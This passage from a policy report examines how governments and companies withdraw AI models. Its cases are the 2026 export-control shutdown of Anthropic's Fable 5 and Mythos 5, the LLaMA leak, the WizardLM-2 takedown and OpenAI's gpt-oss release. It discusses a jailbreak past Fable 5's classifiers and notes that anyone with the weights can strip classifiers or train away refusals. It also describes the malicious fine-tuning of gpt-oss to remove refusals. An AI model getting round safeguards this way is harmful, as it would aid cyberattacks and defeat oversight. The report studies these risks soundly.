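Under Krause's test, the answer would depend on what kind of code is released, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. A laboratory that published a small model alongside a paper, so that other researchers could examine how it represents language, could answer those questions better than Defense Distributed did. A company that released weights so that customers could run a coding assistant would have a harder time. The test comes from one appeals court, and the Supreme Court may replace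 it.

Mark and Scher think courts would probably uphold a requirement to get approval before release even if weights are speech, because a licensing process can include legal safeguards for developers. The State Department's process had few. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that publishers could not go to court to challenge either a decision that they needed a license or a refusal to grant one. A statute that let developers appeal quickly to a judge would meet that objection, but it would also need deadlines that the agency kept. The State Department was supposed to rule on Defense Distributed's files within 45 days, and it took nearly two years.

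## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: a hosted model switched off by export control

In June 2026 the US government used export law again, this time on two AI models whose users had no copies. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, switched both off within hours of receiving a letter from the Commerce Department. The public one was running again less than three weeks later. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

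### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners who use it to defend computer networks. Fable 5 went on general release with extra safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers resembling dangerous hacking work.

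The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was removing both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

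Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Customers held no copies, so the action was a withdrawal rather than a recall.

Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed off. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to supply Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of approved companies and federal agencies at over 100. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

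On June 30 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for both models, according to the letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic continued to limit Mythos 5 to the approved American organizations for the time being and said it was coordinating with the government on wider access, though it no longer needed a license.

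### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The Commerce Department had once written a rule specifically for AI models, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Its export control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published the framework on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The framework amended the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. It added the weights of certain closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights, to the regulations' list of controlled items as item 4E091.

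Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, which the bureau used as a stand-in for a model's capability. Sending the weights of a model above that threshold to any country would have required a license. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* lists 18 destinations, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, for which the bureau expected to approve applications. The bureau expected to refuse applications for all other destinations.

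The rule controlled the export of model weights. The bureau wanted the weights of the most advanced American models to leave the country only under strict security, because each copy stored abroad is another that could be stolen. The rule did not prevent companies from selling access to foreigners, since a customer in Paris who sent questions to a model in Virginia would not have received any weights.

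Item 4E091 did not cover published weights, and it also excluded some closed models. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), it excluded any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one, measured by training operations. If one company had a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and another then published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶, the item would no longer have covered the first company's model. The item also excluded closed models built from published weights, provided the additional training came to no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher.

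This made some sense, because licensing a model's weights is of no use when better weights are free to download. But the rule would have restricted companies that kept their weights secret and not those that published them. The difference mattered little in January 2025, because the bureau believed that no existing model met the item's terms.

No company ever had to comply with the framework. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the bureau announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the rule. It told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a formal regulation. More than a year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic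 did not rely on the rule.

### What the letter controlled

The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the bureau privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The bureau can send one without first proposing a rule and inviting comments, and it has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic had no license for the bureau to suspend, because it had not needed one until 5:21 p.m. that Friday. The letter created the requirement and put the company in breach unless it stopped the export at once.

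According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He did cite his legal authority. Mayer Brown identifies two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
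- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the bureau to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second provision covers a short list of countries, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but calls the worldwide requirement "without precedent".

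The ban also applied inside the United States because the deemed-export rule counts releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country. The rule does not treat lawful permanent residents as foreign, but it covers visiting students, engineers on temporary visas and some of the people who built Fable 5.

Anthropic shut off the models for Americans as well because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address gives a rough location but doesn't show citizenship. Many requests also come through software rather than directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies embed such models in internal tools and automated agents, so a request from an American firm's software may originate with a foreign employee unknown to Anthropic.

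The June 26 letter avoided this problem by approving whole organizations, including their foreign staff. Anthropic then only needed to know which customer an account belonged to. If Lutnick had drafted the first letter the same way, some American customers might never have lost access.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everybody and knew that Anthropic could comply only by removing it. Some evidence supports this. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps for a few weeks. Barring only foreigners would not have met that aim. If Transformer is right, the government used an export power to stop sales to its own citizens.

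### Whether access is an export

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might control: the weights, the model's dangerous outputs and any use of the running model. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them alone would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards.

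Outputs could also qualify, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might count. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter named the two models, not any class of answers, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help produce.

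The government's position is weakest on access. The bureau issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of software as something other than an export, and Mayer Brown notes that these were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

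The government's best counterargument may be distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's replies to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, extract its models' abilities this way. If users can reproduce much of a model from its answers, the line between using it and receiving it becomes less clear. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The comparison holds only as long as distillation is about as laborious as reverse engineering, and Anthropic's complaints suggest that its rivals find distillation worth the effort.

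Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive set aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

### Why the order worked

The order applied to one company's supply of two named models, so it was in effect a control on deployment. When it arrived, the weights were still with Anthropic and its cloud partners. Customers could also reach Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but these are large American companies under contract with Anthropic, which could have them close access. After the order, no outside customer could use either model. Anthropic still had the weights, and the order did not stop its American employees from running them.

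Commerce did not need resident inspectors to check whether Anthropic had obeyed, because any customer could see that the service was unavailable. But nobody outside the company would have noticed if foreign employees had kept using the models.

The company also had a lot to lose, including a planned stock market listing, which a thief or an anonymous uploader would not have. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that a recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion and that it had filed confidentially for the listing that month.

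Restarting Fable 5 was far quicker than restarting Peach Bottom, because Anthropic needed only to change the safeguards around the model. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. All requests go through servers that Anthropic controls or has contracts for, so the new classifier applied to every user from the day Fable 5 returned.

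The two June letters let Commerce control timing much as the NRC did during Unit 2's staged restart. Lutnick could admit a hundred organizations, watch what happened and remove any of them.

### If Anthropic had published the weights

If Anthropic had instead put the underlying model's weights on a public download page on June 9, people would have had three days to copy them by the evening of June 12. Lutnick's letter could have closed Anthropic's service and the download page, but it would not have affected those copies.

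Commerce would also have had a weaker legal basis for acting against published weights. The Harvard essay cites section 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts widely disseminated software, as a possible defense for Anthropic even with a hosted model. That defense would be much stronger for weights that anyone could download. Item 4E091 would not have covered them either, because it excluded published weights even before the government abandoned it. And if the regulations did not cover the weights, Commerce could hardly have used them to stop cloud companies from renting out the model to foreign customers.

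The new classifier would also have been of little use, because classifiers run as separate programs alongside the model and anyone with the weights can leave them out. Refusals trained into the model would have stayed in the weights, but users could have removed them through further training. If Anthropic had published an improved version in July, anyone who preferred the June version could have kept using it.

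The government issued its order three days after launch, based on a report it received when the model was already in wide use. Because the model was hosted, the order still took it away from everyone. If the weights had been published, the order would have had to come before the June 9 launch to have the same effect.

### The dispute over the safeguards

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein summarizes the government's version, which David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave publicly. In that account, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could bypass Fable 5's protections. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the export control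 as a last resort.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws. It reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to remove a model, new releases would "essentially halt" across the industry.

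Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a product to defend. In its first statement, on June 12, it described only a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, though it said that every other model it tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

The government has published even less. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found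 them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the order. But even strong safeguards could be too weak for a model with unusually dangerous abilities, and the official quoted by Axios seemed worried about the model as a whole.

The disagreement is largely about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the bypass added almost nothing, and anyone who wanted the same help could have got it elsewhere throughout the 18 days. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Representative Sam Liccardo's office. They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested all models against one standard, and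 what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its drafting partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would give both sides specific criteria to debate, though companies that sell the models would be writing it.

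### Licensing without a statute

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an order that appeared to rule out licensing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners. An unsigned draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

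Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the June 12 letter a stark contradiction of this promise. The letter did contradict it as policy, but the disclaimer's legal effect is narrow, because it means only that this section creates no licensing power. Another section preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, and Commerce claimed to be using one of them.

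OpenAI's next release showed how a voluntary system can work when companies know that such a letter is possible. The company had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on June 26 only to a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news", and OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

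No public order or license requirement applied to GPT-5.6. OpenAI could in theory have refused the government's request, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's model. When a congressman asked Kessler in July whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward, he answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Such a request is also harder to challenge than an order, because the company has agreed to it and there is no decision for a judge to review.

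The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. Developers outside the talks therefore cannot read the rules the government uses to review their competitors.

Transformer complains that this licensing regime has no thresholds, formal testing process or statutory basis, and that it acts only after customers depend on a model. The Center for American Progress worries more about favoritism. It warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, and points out that the Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, has less sympathy for Anthropic. He thinks a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect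 a government to believe it.

Few of these critics object to the power itself. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may need to restrict a model temporarily, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued the same month for a government power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. On June 12, his company objected to the process, which it said should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

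The main argument for the letter is speed. If officials believed that attackers could soon misuse Fable 5, they could not spend months writing a rule. Kessler told the committee that such letters, unlike license applications, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But an agency can act quickly and still give reasons. The NRC's Peach Bottom order also took effect at once, under a procedure that required reasons and allowed a hearing. Bills now in Congress, including the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, would replace this use of export law with powers written for AI.

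The August framework may also leave out the models that most need review before release. *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* (Park, 2026) reports that officials briefed the industry on August 4 and that the 30 days of early access apply only to closed models. That account is thinly sourced, and the text that would confirm it is not public. If it is correct, the government is reviewing closed models, which it could still switch off after release, but not open-weight models, which it could not. That choice came under more pressure once Chinese developers published models close to the frontier.

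## LLaMA and WizardLM-2: a leaked model and a release its maker took back

Meta and Microsoft have both tried to withdraw model weights that other people already had. Meta shared its LLaMA models with approved researchers in February 2023, and one of them leaked the models within days. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2, then deleted it a few hours later because the team had skipped a required safety test. No government ordered either company to act, so both had to rely on their own powers and the cooperation of hosting sites. Copies of both companies' models were still online in the summer of 2026.

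### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Anyone could get the code for running them, but Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case, and it forbade commercial use. According to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, Meta reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on many tests. That version could run on a single data-center processor, which cost a few dollars an hour to rent.

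On March 3 someone posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent also send pieces of its files to other users, so there is no central server to close. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone asked Meta, on its page at the code-hosting site GitHub, to add the torrent to the official documentation. An engineer told The Verge that he had compared the leaked files with Meta's and that they matched.

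Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts online as shawwn (2023), has described downloading the leaked model. He started the torrent, which would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the download link that Meta had sent to the approved recipient who leaked the model. The link still worked, and within about half an hour Presser was running LLaMA from files downloaded from Meta's own servers. He told his followers, and Meta shut the link off within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying everything to a storage service that charges nothing for outgoing data, and changed his download script to fetch the weights from there. He assumes that thousands of people used it, but he had no count.

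Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker because it had probably given each applicant a separate link. Meta would not discuss the origin of the leak with The Verge, and it does not appear to have named anyone since.

### Meta's takedown requests

Meta also asked Hugging Face to remove copies of LLaMA. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, osanseviero, posted one of these complaints publicly and invited Meta and the uploader to respond there. Hugging Face complied with the requests. On March 20 a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which named Presser's download script. GitHub removed 403 repositories because the notice alleged that most of the copies other users had made of the script also infringed. The script contained no weights, only instructions for downloading them, and people who had already run it kept what they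 had downloaded.

The notice claimed that Meta owned the copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA, although no court has settled whether copyright protects weights. GitHub didn't have to decide that question, because US copyright law shields a hosting company from liability for what its users post if it promptly removes material that a rights holder complains about. The user can object, and the site may then restore the material unless the rights holder sues. A developer can therefore get files removed from a large American site quickly without going to court. The process doesn't work against sites that ignore American law or people who already have the files.

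### The senators' letter

On June 6, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate, 2023). They said Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated", and asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to track copies since. They also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the weights to itself and letting researchers use the model over a network or in a restricted environment.

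The last question was the most useful, since Meta could have switched such a model off. But the senators acknowledged a drawback, writing that having the full model allows research and testing that are harder to do with closed systems.

The senators' evidence of harm was thin. They cited people who had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and they found it "easy to imagine" spammers and criminals adopting the model. They also noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message from a supposed son begging for money, while LLaMA would. The Verge had quoted the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who knew of no documented cases of the malicious use that people had long predicted for language models. Neither side could know much so soon after the leak. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that experts saw the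 letter itself as a danger to open-source AI.

The letter had no legal force. Meta had already said that the leak would not end its open research, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023). Six weeks after the letter, Meta published Llama 2, whose weights businesses could use too.

By then, developers had built other models on LLaMA. Researchers at Stanford trained the 7-billion-weight version to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. They took their chatbot offline shortly afterward because of its wrong answers and rising costs. OSAI Index's *WizardLM* lists the first WizardLM, which Microsoft and Peking University released in April 2023, as another model built on LLaMA 7B. Neither project necessarily relied on the leak, since researchers could apply to Meta for the weights.

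### WizardLM-2, April 2024

The WizardLM team announced WizardLM-2, its second generation of models, on April 15, 2024. It published two models, one with 7 billion weights and one called 8x22B with 141 billion, and promised a third within days. The team had made 8x22B by further training a model from the French company Mistral. It reported that when people compared the models' answers, 8x22B fell only slightly behind GPT-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023.

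The weights were taken down a few hours later. WizardLM apologized on Hugging Face, explaining that it had missed a required toxicity test because it had not released a model for months and did not know the new procedure. According to a news report relayed by Slashdot, Microsoft requires a Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, after testing whether it can do harmful things such as creating violent or disturbing content. Microsoft thus had a small licensing system, which failed because the researchers could upload the files without the board's approval.

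The team also made all its older WizardLM models and datasets private, and Hugging Face announced that some demonstration programs would fail as a result. People had been downloading those models more than 100,000 times a month in total. Many programs fetch a model from the site when they start, so the withdrawal hurt people who had relied on the site instead of keeping a copy.

The takedown did little to stop WizardLM-2. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the model in those few hours and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a company that rented out AI models, already had it running. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* explains that the company listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it expected to swap in better variants. As the title indicates, OctoAI also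 published results for toxicity, the kind of test that Microsoft's team had skipped.

The team had promised to release the model again once it finished the test. It does not appear to have done so.

### What the terms of use allowed

The people who re-uploaded WizardLM-2 had permission because the team had released both models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software license. It lets anyone copy, change, sell and redistribute the work, as long as they pass on the license and notices and mark the files they have changed. This permission is perpetual and irrevocable under the license, so deleting the download page did not cancel it.

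Microsoft might have argued that its researchers had no authority to grant those terms without the safety board's approval, but that argument would have been hard to make against strangers who had downloaded the files from Microsoft's own Hugging Face page. The company declined to comment to 404 Media, and the team's apology did not ask anyone to delete a copy. In this report's terms, Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 but never attempted a recall.

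The unreleased third model was to be released under Meta's Llama 2 terms, which let Meta end its agreement with a user who breaks the rules. The user must then delete the model. This is in effect a private recall power, but to use it Meta has to know who the user is and trust them to delete every copy.

Copies of LLaMA and WizardLM-2 ended up on the same websites, although Meta had never allowed the public to share LLaMA and Microsoft's team had released WizardLM-2 under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone share it. A statute can forbid what a company's terms allow. If publishing WizardLM-2 had required a government license, a regulator with authority over Hugging Face could have ordered it to remove the re-uploads, even though Apache 2.0 permitted them.

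### How the copies multiplied

The most visible copies are on Hugging Face. *llama-7b*, an unofficial upload of LLaMA 7B by huggyllama, was downloaded 193,615 times in one month in early 2025. In June 2026 its page still showed 189,033 downloads, although Meta and others had released far better models of that size. Some of that traffic is probably software that fetches the file automatically. According to the page, only people Meta has approved should use the weights. The page doesn't show whether the files came from the leak, and nobody could find out by examining them, because leaked and authorized copies are identical.

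In early 2025 the same page listed 590 adapters for LLaMA 7B. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behavior when loaded with it. The page also listed 17 versions that had been trained further and three that had been compressed.

The re-uploaded WizardLM-2 has a smaller following. In July 2026, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page showed 9,808 downloads in a month, more than two years after Microsoft's team deleted the original.

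Some companies rent out access to these copies, so their customers need neither the file nor the hardware to run it. Featherless' *llama-7b-hf* (2023) offers a copy of LLaMA 7B that someone posted on March 27, 2023, a week after Meta's notice to GitHub, and it was still listed in June 2026. Featherless also listed alpindale's copy of WizardLM-2 in May 2026.

Compression lets people with smaller computers run a model. At two bytes per weight, the 141 billion weights of WizardLM-2 8x22B take up 282 gigabytes. mlx-community's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-4bit* stores each weight in about half a byte, so the model fits in 15 files of roughly 5 gigabytes each. MaziyarPanahi's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF* offers versions from eight bits per weight down to two. At two bits the model would need about 35 gigabytes, though its answers would be noticeably worse.

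People also merge models, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding weights of two models with the same structure. The merged model may keep abilities from both, but it contains neither original file. A takedown order would have to specify whether a model that is half WizardLM-2 counts as WizardLM-2.

### Why matching hashes finds only exact copies

A hosting site can easily find exact copies of a file by running every file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which reduces a file of any size to a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, regardless of its name or who uploads it, and in practice two different files never share one. If Meta had given Hugging Face the hashes of its official LLaMA files, the site could have found every unaltered copy and blocked new ones.

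But hash functions are built so that even the smallest change to a file produces an unrelated number. If someone changed the last digit of one of LLaMA's weights, the model would give practically the same answers, but its hash would match nothing on the list. The list would therefore miss the compressed, merged and further-trained versions unless someone found each one and added its hash.

Most of the people who changed these files were not trying to hide anything. One copy, *LLama 7B Hugging Face model*, has different files because its uploader used a version converted for Hugging Face's software. The uploader took the usage notice from another copy and offers to delete the model if it breaks a policy. The page lacks the labels Hugging Face uses to trace which models descend from others, so a search of LLaMA's family tree could easily miss it. The model had three downloads in the month before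 someone recorded the page.

An investigator who has both files can do better by comparing the weights themselves. Rounding changes each weight only slightly, so a compressed copy still closely resembles its source. A model given a little further training usually does too. A developer could also make different tiny changes to the weights it gives each recipient, so that a leaked copy would point to the leaker, though heavy rounding might erase them. Both methods require a file to examine, and a company that rents out a model sends customers only the model's answers.

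Torrents are easier to watch in one respect, because anyone who joins one can see the internet addresses of the others sharing it at that moment. Copyright owners have long used these addresses to pursue people who share films. But an address identifies a connection, not a person, and users can hide it by routing their traffic through another company. No method can find a copy on an unplugged drive.

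### The odds of deleting every copy

Suppose a regulator orders everyone who holds a model to delete it, and each holder independently obeys with a probability of 99.9%. That is a very generous assumption, since most of them have little reason to cooperate. With 1,000 holders, the chance that no copy survives is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With 10,000 holders, it is about one in 22,000.

| Holders | Expected number who keep a copy | Chance that no copy survives | Obedience needed from each holder for a 99% chance that none survives |
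|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 99.999% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 99.9999% |

The first row of the table covers cases like a company that has lent its weights to ten laboratories, where a recall could plausibly succeed. LLaMA was in a similar position, perhaps with more recipients, until March 3, 2023. Within days it had moved toward the bottom of the table.

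The calculation depends heavily on the holders acting independently. If all 1,000 acted as one, for example because they kept their only copies on the same website, the chance of complete deletion would be 99.9%. If 999 were certain to obey and one was certain to refuse, the average chance of obeying would still be 99.9%, but the chance of complete deletion would be zero. A popular model is probably closer to the second case, since a few people will keep it precisely because someone has told them not to. When Meta closed the download link, Presser responded by building a public mirror.

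The table also leaves out new copies. Anyone who still has a copy can upload the model again the next day, so the regulator would have to repeat the effort for as long as anyone wanted the model.

### What fewer copies still achieve

A regulator could still reduce the number of people who use a model by getting companies to stop hosting it, because most people don't own a computer that can run a large one. Stella Biderman, who directed the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, told The Verge in 2023 that hardware would be the "number one constraint" on using LLaMA. If companies like Featherless dropped WizardLM-2, their customers would have to find the files and a machine with enough memory. Removing LLaMA 7B from Hugging Face would also make its adapters useless to anyone without a copy of the model, since an adapter does nothing by itself.

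Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, gave the main argument against relying on this. He told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA in "the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Takedowns would have the same effect, because law-abiding people would be the first to give up the model.

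How much that matters depends on the danger. Spam and harassment grow with the number of people who find a model convenient, and many spammers will use whatever is easiest to get. Making a model harder to find and run should therefore reduce these harms if equally good models aren't available elsewhere. But a capable group that could use a model to build a biological weapon needs only one copy. To keep the model from such a group, the regulator would need nearly every copy deleted, and the table shows how unlikely that is once a thousand people hold the weights.

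### Thefts of weights

The person who leaked LLaMA had received the weights with Meta's approval. No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed an outright theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026, although accusations of stealing have been common. Transformer reported in July 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had called it stealing when Chinese companies used distillation, training models on the answers of Claude and ChatGPT.

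*Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) is about reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model works through before it answers. Xint, a security company, says a flaw in OpenAI's systems let its researchers move such traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. The researchers did not obtain any model's weights.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice, and a company that does notice may prefer not to announce it. The public learned of the LLaMA leak on the day it happened because the leaker posted a link. A foreign intelligence service that stole a frontier model would probably keep the copy to itself, and a regulator might not know it existed. Developers can guard their servers better, or tie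 weights to particular hardware so that a stolen file won't run elsewhere.

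## OpenAI's gpt-oss: deciding on a release that cannot be undone

Microsoft's researchers tried to take back WizardLM-2 and failed. OpenAI knew that it could not take back gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, once it published them on August 5, 2025, so it checked them beforehand. No law required it to ask anyone's permission, but it tested the models against its own safety policy and took outside advice before deciding to release them. A government that granted one-time release permissions would also have to make decisions it could not reverse.

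### Two delays

Early in 2025, Sam Altman said in a Reddit reply, reproduced by Willison, that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, but that not everyone at the company agreed. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company had published no open model since GPT-2, an early forerunner of ChatGPT.

Altman planned to release the model in June, then postponed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). On July 11, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again, this time to run more safety tests, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, who worked on the model, made the same point in a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release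 of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025): "This one can't be deprecated." Deprecating a hosted model means retiring it.

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion weights. OpenAI stored most of them in just over four bits each, so the file is about 65 gigabytes and the model runs on a single data-center processor. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight such processors, so far more people can afford the hardware to run gpt-oss. OpenAI published both models with a usage policy and under Apache 2.0, the same irrevocable license as WizardLM-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that attackers could retrain the models to do harm, and that the company could then neither add safeguards nor "revoke access".

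### The worst-case study

Developers had usually assessed open-weight models by measuring how often they refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which attackers can change. So they retrained gpt-oss-120b to make it as dangerous as they could, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

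OpenAI imagined an attacker with machine-learning skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, which barely affected its general abilities. The team then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and another for hacking, with puzzles from security competitions.

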